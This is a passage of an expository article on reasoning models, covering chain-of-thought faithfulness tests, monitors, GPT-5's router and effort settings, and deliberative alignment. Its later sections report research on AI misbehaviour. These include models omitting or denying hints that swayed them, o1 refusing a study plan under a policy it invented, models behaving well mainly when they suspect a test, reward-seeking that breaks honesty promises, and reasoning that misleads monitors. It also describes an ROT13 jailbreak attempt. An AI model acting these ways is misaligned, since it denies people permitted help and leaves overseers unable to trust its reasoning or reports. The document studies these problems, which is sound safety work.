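2. It answers the question again, this time with a hint that favours a particular option.
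3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is then

switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made the models rely on hints more often, because doing so earned rewards, but they disclosed this in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

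Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The 12 models switched to it in 10,276 cases and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also made a large difference:

| Hint | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
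| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention social pressure and most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules. A monitor looking for cheating would therefore do better than one looking for flattery. Young also cites an experiment in which R1 disclosed harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

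How often R1 discloses hints depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young found 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser criterion could explain the difference from Chen and colleagues' result. The grading method can also matter a lot, since two of Young's methods gave rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for the same Qwen3.5-27B answers.

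Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model disclosed only 7% of the cues that influenced it, while R1 disclosed 59%. Reasoning models may therefore give a more truthful account of what influenced them than their predecessors did.

The test also makes models look less truthful than they are. A small change to a prompt can randomly change a model's answer. With four options, about a third of these switches would land on the hinted answer. The hint would not have caused them, so a truthful chain of thought would not mention it.

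The final answer a user sees can be much less informative than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the information, though final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a monitor needs access to the chain of thought to catch most of these cases.

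### How people explain their choices

People also give false accounts of why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead offer reasons that seem plausible.

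Wason and Evans had drawn a similar conclusion from the four-card puzzle, and some reasoning models similarly deny what influenced their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while giving answers that depended on a hint.

But the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, too late to affect the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help cause the answer even if its account of the other causes is wrong.

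### Text that affects the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing or removing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four methods from earlier work: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on it.

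Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used such methods to argue against relying on hint tests. They point out that any account of a network's computation in words must leave something out, and that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. They also estimated how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, and found that text that never mentions the hint can still carry part of the effect. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for option B, which then makes "B" the likely answer. The argument helped produce the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model argued for B.

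Their other evidence is mixed. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test in three small models and replaced each chain with three dots. In many conditions this changed the answer less than 20% of the time. Much of that text therefore had little effect on the answer.

They also asked whether a model would mention the hint at least once if it could write several chains of thought. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, one model's rate was close to 90%. For two other types of hint, more attempts made little difference. But even a model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone monitoring a model normally has only one chain of thought to read. In the ACL 2026 version, Zaman and Srivastava extend their criticism of the hint test to reasoning models.

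Hint tests may also be too easy to reveal much about dangerous reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It reproduced Anthropic's earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but noted that a model could use those hints without writing anything down, since a hint that gives the answer as "A" leaves nothing to work out.

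METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and added them to math questions that the models could not solve unaided. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, and a model that gives it must have used the clue. In 21,272 attempts with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

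This standard of faithfulness is looser than Anthropic's. A chain of thought meets it by showing the calculation, even if the model says the numbers came from a dream. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed to mention even difficult clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about using them.

For a control layer, though, the looser standard may be enough. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and the models' responses and reasoning, but not the clues. It identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where the model had solved the problem itself. That false-alarm rate would be a problem if misconduct were rare. If one response in 1,000 involved misconduct, only about one flag in 39 would be correct.

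How much a monitor can learn from the text thus depends on how much the model needs to write. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought and measures their effect on what follows. It likewise links the causal role of the text to the difficulty of the task. But a later model may not need written reasoning for a task that requires it today. Yu and colleagues trained a model to do some of its work without the text, and larger models can do more without it even without such training.

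Developers may also be able to train models to give more truthful accounts. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a small experiment with gpt-oss-20b on questions containing cues. Training raised a monitor's score from 0.47 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a single run that cost about $6. It is not yet known whether the improvement would extend to influences that the training did not cover.

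Some of the text may have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A reader could easily mistake the extra text for careful checking, and the user still has to wait for it and usually pay for it.

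## Products that decide how long a model should think

Companies that sell reasoning models have to decide how much reasoning to use on each question. A long chain of thought may help a model get a difficult proof right, but it only delays the answer to a question about the capital of France. A company can use a router to send each question to a fast or a slow model, offer a single model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, or let the model set the length of its own reasoning.

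### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Until then, ChatGPT users had picked from a menu of models such as 4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users would no longer need to choose the "right" one. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them.

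According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of routing dated from around 2018, and that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had used a router too.

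SOFAI's metacognitive module has a fast answer to examine, but the GPT-5 router chose between models before either had replied. The router had to estimate from the conversation so far how hard the next answer would be, which is difficult with trick questions because they look easy.

The training signals had a similar gap. Users may switch to the slower model when they notice a bad answer, which suggests that the router chose wrongly, but they have no reason to switch if they believe the answer. Measuring correctness can fill this gap only for questions whose answers OpenAI can check.

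The router broke down on its first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He said OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between the two models. Users could not easily tell whether a poor answer meant that the model was weak or that the router had failed to call a stronger one.

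Many users were also upset because OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. OpenAI then let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Altman still expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

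In September 2025, OpenAI began testing routing for a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system might send individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The trigger here is the possible harm from a bad answer, one of the three triggers that Booch and colleagues had suggested. The router has to detect that the topic is sensitive, but it doesn't have to estimate how difficult the question is.

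### Why OpenAI withdrew it for most users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on its free plan and its $5-a-month Go plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. According to WIRED's report, *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), the change affected hundreds of millions of people. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

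OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* says the company removed the model router for free users "to maximize choice". This is odd, because users kept the manual option and lost the automatic one. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a more plausible account. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but it had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because they preferred speed to better answers.

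Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to money. Both explanations could be true, since a reasoning model takes longer and costs more to run. We can't infer from either explanation whether the router was choosing well. Even if it had correctly identified every hard question, people would have had to wait for answers, and some would have preferred a worse answer immediately.

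The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught its users that slower answers are often better. That might help with questions that matter to users, but someone who wants a quick fact is right not to wait, and a router can't easily predict from a question how much the answer matters.

### What replaced it in ChatGPT

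For paying users, OpenAI turned automatic routing into one setting among several. In March 2026 it moved the option into a configuration menu and called it "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it replaced the old choices with levels called Instant, Medium and High, plus further levels for Pro subscribers. It also let users decide whether Instant could switch to Medium automatically. Free and Go users got a "Think" button on the web in August.

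The router's two models have also largely become one. The GPT-5 system card had announced a plan to combine them "in the near future". By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers chatting with GPT-6 used GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and the separate Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra.

Choosing a level doesn't guarantee a particular amount of reasoning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two levels of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" level as well, and restored it on 4 February. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models.

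Other features save time without a choice between two models. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has had "Fast answers" for common factual questions, which it uses when it has a "high-confidence answer ready". This reliance on confidence resembles the "feeling of rightness" that Thompson and colleagues studied in people, and it can likewise let a confident error through. GPT-6 can also begin its answer while still reasoning and add more findings later. Like the Talker in Google DeepMind's sleep coach, it shortens the wait, but users may act on the first part before the rest arrives.

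### One model with adjustable effort

Anthropic combined fast and slow answers in one model from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could either answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and developers could set a maximum number of tokens for the reasoning. Anthropic compared this design to people's use of one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. The comparison fits Kahneman's view that neither of his two systems is located in a particular part of the brain, but it doesn't show how to decide when to reflect.

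With a token budget, the developer decides how long the model should think, and may have to do so before seeing the question. A budget of 2,000 tokens could be more than one question needs but cut off useful work on another. The budget limits only the model's reasoning, while the "effort" setting that Anthropic added later influences how many tokens the model uses for everything, including its final text and tool use.

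With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic began to replace fixed thinking budgets with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. Earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.5 still need a budget, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's *自适应思考* ("Adaptive thinking") recommends the change because adaptive thinking improves performance more reliably than a fixed budget, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement.

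The effort setting remains, as a way to influence the model's decision. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels:

| Effort | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Low | Reasons as little as possible and skips it for simple tasks |
| Medium | Reasons moderately and may skip it for simple questions |
| High (default) | Almost always reasons, and deeply on complex tasks |
| Extra high | Always reasons deeply |
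| Max | Always reasons, with no constraint on depth |

Anthropic calls this "soft guidance". The program writes the chosen level into the prompt, and Claude takes it into account along with the question. The same network therefore estimates the difficulty, decides whether to deliberate, and deliberates. As with other reasoning models, nobody can inspect the rule that Claude applied.

Developers can also influence how much a model thinks by giving it instructions in ordinary words. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a difficult request, or telling the model in advance to reason only when it will clearly help. One of its sample instructions ends "When in doubt, respond directly." In De Neys's model of human reasoning, doubt about an answer starts deliberation. Anthropic's instruction refers to doubt about whether reasoning would help, but a model could easily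 apply it to doubt about its answer. Anthropic warns that such instructions are sensitive to wording and may lower quality, and it advises developers to test them.

Switching between levels can add to the cost. Providers store the results of processing a long conversation so that they don't have to reprocess it for each new message. On Claude, changing the effort level between messages makes the stored results unusable, because the level is part of the prompt. A controller that lowers the effort for one easy question might therefore raise the total cost. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a way to change the level during a conversation without losing the stored results.

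OpenAI gave developers a similar setting before it withdrew the router. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced a "minimal" level for faster answers without extensive reasoning. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's later models also adjust how much they reason within each level, using fewer tokens for simpler tasks. At both companies, therefore, the setting and the model together determine how much the model reasons.

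These are the options that developers had with some of the leading models in late 2026:

| Model | Effort levels | Can developers switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | five, high by default | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | no "none" level | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low to max, medium by default | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none to max, medium by default | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | none to max | yes |

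Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5.2 rejects any request to disable thinking. The model still decides when to think, so it may answer some requests without reasoning first. Developers can switch off thinking in Claude Opus 5, but only at high effort or below, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The details for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, come from *Reasoning effort*, documentation by Doubleword, a company that hosts such models.

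Claude Sonnet 4.6 can decide whether to reason. Halimeh and colleagues' claim, in their 2026 study of shopping agents, that language models do not switch between fast and slow modes by themselves as people do is therefore now only partly true. They tested Sonnet 4.6 but fixed its reasoning level for the experiment.

The Chinese company Alibaba went in the opposite direction. Its Qwen3 models of April 2025 combined a thinking and a non-thinking mode, and users could turn reasoning off by adding "/no_think" to a message. In July 2025, the Qwen team announced that it would train separate models instead, to get the best possible quality from each. The separate models scored higher than their predecessor, but the team had also trained them further, so the scores don't show how much the separation helped. Separation could still help, because training one network both to answer briefly and to reason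 at length may force a compromise. However, the user or a router then has to choose between the two models.

### When more reasoning doesn't help

In *S1-Bench*, named after System 1, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on questions easy enough for small models without reasoning training to answer. The reasoning models' responses were on average 15.5 times as long as the small models'. The reasoning models often reached the right answer early but kept going, and some made many errors. Reasoning past the point where it helps is called overthinking.

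A long chain of thought is weak evidence of overthinking by itself. Models tend to write more about harder questions and get more of them wrong, so wrong answers can have longer chains of thought even when the extra reasoning helps. A fair test gives the same model the same questions at different reasoning settings. When Gong and colleagues did this with stories about people's beliefs, o3 did worse at its highest setting than at its lowest. Reasoning helped in some of their other tests, so no single setting suits every kind of question.

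The shopping agents are another reason not to use one rule for all models. Halimeh and colleagues found that high reasoning reduced the influence of a preselected product mainly in each company's larger model, and increased the influence of customer ratings mainly in the smaller ones. A company that tests an effort level on a large model and then moves to a smaller, cheaper one may therefore get different behaviour as well as lower accuracy.

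Ziabari and colleagues provide some evidence for intermediate settings. They trained seven more models on mixtures of their "System 1" and "System 2" answers, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of each, and accuracy changed steadily from one extreme to the other. But the two kinds of answer differed in style, not length, so a company can't use the result to decide how many tokens to buy.

OpenAI recommends the "xhigh" effort level only when a developer's tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. It also tells developers not to treat effort as the main way to fix poor quality. A model that has misunderstood its instructions can reason for longer and still do the wrong task.

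### How much a right answer has to be worth

Suppose a fast answer costs 1 cent and is right 80% of the time, while a slow answer costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time. The price difference is realistic. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the developer pays for about seven times as many tokens as the user reads. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents.

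Let *V* be the value of a right answer compared with a wrong one, in cents. Using the slow model for every question is better than using the fast one if

0.9*V* − 10 > 0.8*V* − 1

which gives *V* > 90. A right answer has to be worth more than 90 cents, because the company has to buy ten slow answers, at 9 cents extra each, to get one more right answer on average.

Waiting raises the threshold. If the delay costs the user the equivalent of *d* cents, slow reasoning is worthwhile only if *V* > 90 + 10*d*. With *d* = 20, a right answer has to be worth more than $2.90. In a free product, the company pays for the reasoning, while the user gets the better answer and does the waiting. The company may therefore withdraw slow answers even when their total benefit exceeds their cost.

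A router can do better by using the slow model selectively. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are easy and both models always get them right. The fast model gets all of the other 200 wrong because they are hard, and the slow model gets half of them right. Overall accuracy is still 80% for the fast model and 90% for the slow model.

| Method | Slow answers | Right answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
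| Always fast | 0 | 800 | $10 |
| Always slow | 1,000 | 900 | $100 |
| Perfect router | 200 | 900 | $28 |
| Unreliable router | 300 | 870 | $37 |
| Random choice | 300 | 830 | $37 |

The unreliable router recognises 70% of the hard questions but also sends 20% of the easy ones to the slow model. In general, if it sends a share *h* of the hard questions and a share *f* of the easy ones, it adds 100*h* right answers and costs an extra 9 × (200*h* + 800*f*) cents. It is better than always using the fast model if

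*V* > 18 + 72*f* / *h*

The threshold value of a right answer is 18 cents for the perfect router, where *f* is 0, and about 39 cents for the unreliable one. If the router can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, *f* equals *h* and the threshold returns to 90 cents. It can rise further if hard questions look easy. For a router that sends 20% of the hard questions and 40% of the easy ones to the slow model, the threshold is $1.62.

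The value of a right answer also determines when to stop using an unreliable router. Always using the slow model gives 30 more right answers than this router and costs $63 more, so it is the better choice if a right answer is worth more than $2.10. The router is best if a right answer is worth between 39 cents and $2.10. With a perfect router, sending every question to the slow model would never be worthwhile.

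All of this assumes that reasoning never makes the model get an easy question wrong. If the slow model instead gets 5% of the easy questions wrong, it answers 860 of the 1,000 questions correctly, while the unreliable router answers 862 correctly for little more than a third of the cost.

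## Models that reason over written rules before answering

Companies also use slow thinking to control what a model will do. A chatbot should refuse to help someone plan a robbery but should tell a programmer how to "kill" a running program, and a model that reacts to the wording alone can get both wrong. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train reasoning models to consult written safety rules before they answer. Melody Guan and colleagues, who developed the method, attribute earlier failures partly to the fact that models had to respond instantly and infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

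### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI calls the written rules a safety specification. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. A program gives the model prompts sorted by type of risk, each with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
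4. The program deletes the specification from the prompts. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
5. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, with the judge model scoring new answers.

Because the rule is deleted from the prompt, the model has to learn it to reproduce the reasoning about it. This also keeps prompts short. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also uses written principles, but according to OpenAI, Constitutional AI uses them only to label training examples and doesn't teach the model their text.

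The judge is a language model, so its verdicts are less reliable than the scores DeepSeek's fixed rules gave R1-Zero's mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Deliberative Alignment* that training could reinforce any early mistake, because people check the results only after the training loop has finished.

### An encoded request

In OpenAI's example, a user sent o1 a question in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that "What" becomes "Jung". The user told the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded question. o1 decoded the question letter by letter in its chain of thought. The user was asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without being traced by the police.

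In its chain of thought, the model then compared the request with the policy. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal, but that avoiding the police suggested a crime. It classed the request as seeking help with wrongdoing, which the rules forbid, and identified the cipher as a trick to get round them. The user received a one-sentence refusal.

As in arithmetic, the model needed somewhere to write an intermediate result, here the decoded question that it had to compare with the rule.

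### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The system card for o1 by OpenAI (2024) says the model added "slower, more deliberate reasoning" to "fast, intuitive thinking", which is Kahneman's distinction without the numbers. It compares o1 with GPT-4o, which answers directly:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Unsafe answers in toxic conversations | 5.5% | 2% |
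| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so unsafe answers and needless refusals need to be considered together. On text, o1 produced fewer of both. With images, it produced far fewer needless refusals but slightly more unsafe answers.

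These were good results for 2024, but the two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning over rules. Mowshowitz also points out that the tricks in OpenAI's tests came from people attacking models that didn't reason this way. Attackers could devise new ones aimed at the chain of thought.

A model that works from memory can also misremember the rules. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check 102,443 responses from an early version of o1 for deception. GPT-4o flagged 180, and in 91 of those o1 had withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, o1 recalled that universities warn against cheating with AI, decided that writing the plan would be "doping", and refused. Keeping the specification in the prompt might prevent some of these errors,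 but every request would then need a longer prompt.

Smaller models can learn the style of this reasoning without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to write training examples for six models of up to 14 billion parameters. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about safety. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests whose first answer was unsafe, more than half of the sampled answers were safe.

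The unsafe answers tended to resemble what the model would have produced before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore compared the internal activations of the trained and original models for each of the eight answers, and picked the answer where the activations differed most. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by about 11% and 8%. Picking the answer in which the model was most confident made attacks more successful, by 46% to 87% with one measure of confidence.

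### Herd's three places for safeguards

OpenAI's method puts a safeguard in the reasoning that leads to an answer. Seth Herd's *System 2 Alignment* (2025) explores other places to put safeguards, mainly in agents, which carry out long tasks and take actions with tools. Herd, who has also studied how the brain reasons, describes System 2 as the skilled, repeated use of System 1. He credits Shane Legg of Google DeepMind with an earlier name for the approach, "System 2 safety".

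| | Question it answers | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | What should I do? | Reason over written rules |
| Review | Should this go ahead? | Block a harmful action, or a new subgoal such as hiding a plan from people |
| Thought management | Should I be thinking about this? | Abandon a line of thought that works against the agent's goals |

Review would happen before the agent uses a tool, changes its memory or adopts a new goal. It could also cover changes of belief. For example, an agent with the goal of helping people might decide that "person" means any thinking being, which would change what the goal requires. Herd suggests saving computation by reviewing minor decisions less thoroughly than important ones, which again requires a way to tell them apart.

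Herd expects developers to build these functions anyway, because they make agents more useful. An agent that gets each of five subtasks right 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), unless it catches its mistakes. Thought management would also stop it from spending hundreds of dollars to find a restaurant. Developers could then reuse these functions for safety with little extra work.

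OpenAI has tested deliberation, but Herd supports review and thought management with arguments alone, without experiments. The tests in which GPT-4 criticised its own answers were about correctness. Reviewing conduct might work better or worse, because a broken rule is sometimes easier to spot than a mistake in a graph colouring, and sometimes it is a matter of judgment whether a rule was broken at all.

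Herd finds OpenAI's tests fairly convincing but doesn't think the method aligns a model in the full sense, because it shapes how the model tends to behave rather than what goals it has. Herd is also unsure how to enforce a reviewer's decision, since an agent told to do something else might return to its original plan.

### Training against deception

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, applied deliberative alignment to deception. They trained models to reason before acting about written principles against deceiving people. The models then took fewer covert actions, which are actions hidden from the people they were working for, but still took some.

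The models also often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, then the measured rate of bad behaviour is

*a* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *a*) × *r*ᵤ

where *a* is the share of tests in which the model suspects something, *r*ₛ is its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and *r*ᵤ is its rate in the others. Suppose that a model misbehaves 10% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. After training, it never misbehaves when it suspects one, which is now 80% of the time, but still does so 10% of the time otherwise. The measured rate falls from 10% to 2%, yet its behaviour is unchanged whenever it believes the situation is real.

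To test whether a model behaves well because it suspects it is being evaluated, researchers can remove that suspicion. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour reliably increased when Apollo and OpenAI did this, so suspicion explains some of the good behaviour. It would explain all of the improvement only if misbehaviour returned to its level before the training.

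Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* by examining where such reasoning comes from. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee a task, rather than about the task itself. In the version on OpenAI's alignment blog, they report that metagaming increased during parts of o3's general capabilities training, and that the increase appeared in games and ordinary tests as well as alignment tests. Safety training is therefore not its only source.

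### What the grader rewards

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported a more direct test of whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. These are the rates at which they broke it:

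| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version looked more honest than the early one. A developer using an ordinary test might have preferred the late version, although its honesty depended much more than the early version's on how the documents described the grader.

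Deliberative alignment uses a grader that has the rules, so a model could learn to follow the rules or learn that graders reward following them, and the two would look the same in training. Højmark and colleagues say that the 2025 anti-deception training generalized significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. For their own experiment, they chose versions of o3 that had not had safety training, so the results don't show that such training fails to fix the problem.

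### How much suspicion affects behaviour

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by an AI policy think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is concealing something, because it may not consider whether it is being tested until somebody asks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the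 UK's AI Security Institute, separately measures whether models can spot a test when asked and whether they bring it up themselves.

More realistic tests may not solve the problem. The institute points out that some dangerous behaviour is possible only in high-stakes jobs that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model would have good reason to suspect it was being tested.

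However, suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a high rate of suspicion is a reason to run experiments like Apollo and OpenAI's, but it doesn't by itself invalidate a good result.

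### Better reasons for doing the wrong thing

Critics also object that slow thinking can help a model pursue bad goals as well as good ones. Mowshowitz compares deliberative alignment to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a regulations manual. This helps if the person broadly shares the aims of whoever wrote the manual, but he argues that if an AI's aims are wrong, the method "only helps it to do the wrong thing".

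Howe and Carroll (2025) tested a version of this objection in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3 8B, to comply with harmful requests in one case and, in others, to show preferences such as favouring an immediate payoff over a larger later one. They then added to the prompt a "constitution" that required the opposite behaviour, and had the model reason through it.

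As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and produced more motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion chosen in advance. In one chain of thought, a model concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Such reasoning also misled a small monitor. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly flagged an answer when given only the answer, but approved it when also given the reasoning.

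The resemblance to Wason and Evans's card puzzle comes partly from the experiment's design. In most tasks, Howe and Carroll asked the model for the correct response before taking it through the constitution, which invites rationalisation. When they told the model to follow the constitution directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. They also didn't train the model on the constitution, which deliberative alignment would do. Their experiment is good evidence that reasoning over rules doesn't reliably undo a contrary habit, but weaker evidence about models that have learned the rules.

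A comment on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes similar behavior in more capable models. It reports "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" in which a model interprets its situation so that a misaligned action appears to be what the developers wanted.

Deliberation can also favour good conduct. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose at once. They were more likely to favour it after reasoning, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. Earlier studies had found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to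 deliberate, so a designer who relied on those findings would have predicted the wrong result.

The arguments in the text don't fully explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding random noise inside the network was more likely to reverse dishonest choices than honest ones. They suggest that writing out any long deliberation tends to move a model towards its more stable, honest default. If so, a model whose training had made the dishonest choice more stable might become less honest by deliberating. The experiments measured what models recommended to a user, not what the models would do themselves.

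### Correcting and inspecting the rules

The best reply to the objection is that people can read and change explicit rules. With labelled examples alone, a developer who finds a bad refusal has to guess what the model learned. When the model refused the study plan, its chain of thought showed the invented policy, and OpenAI can automatically generate new training data from a revised specification.

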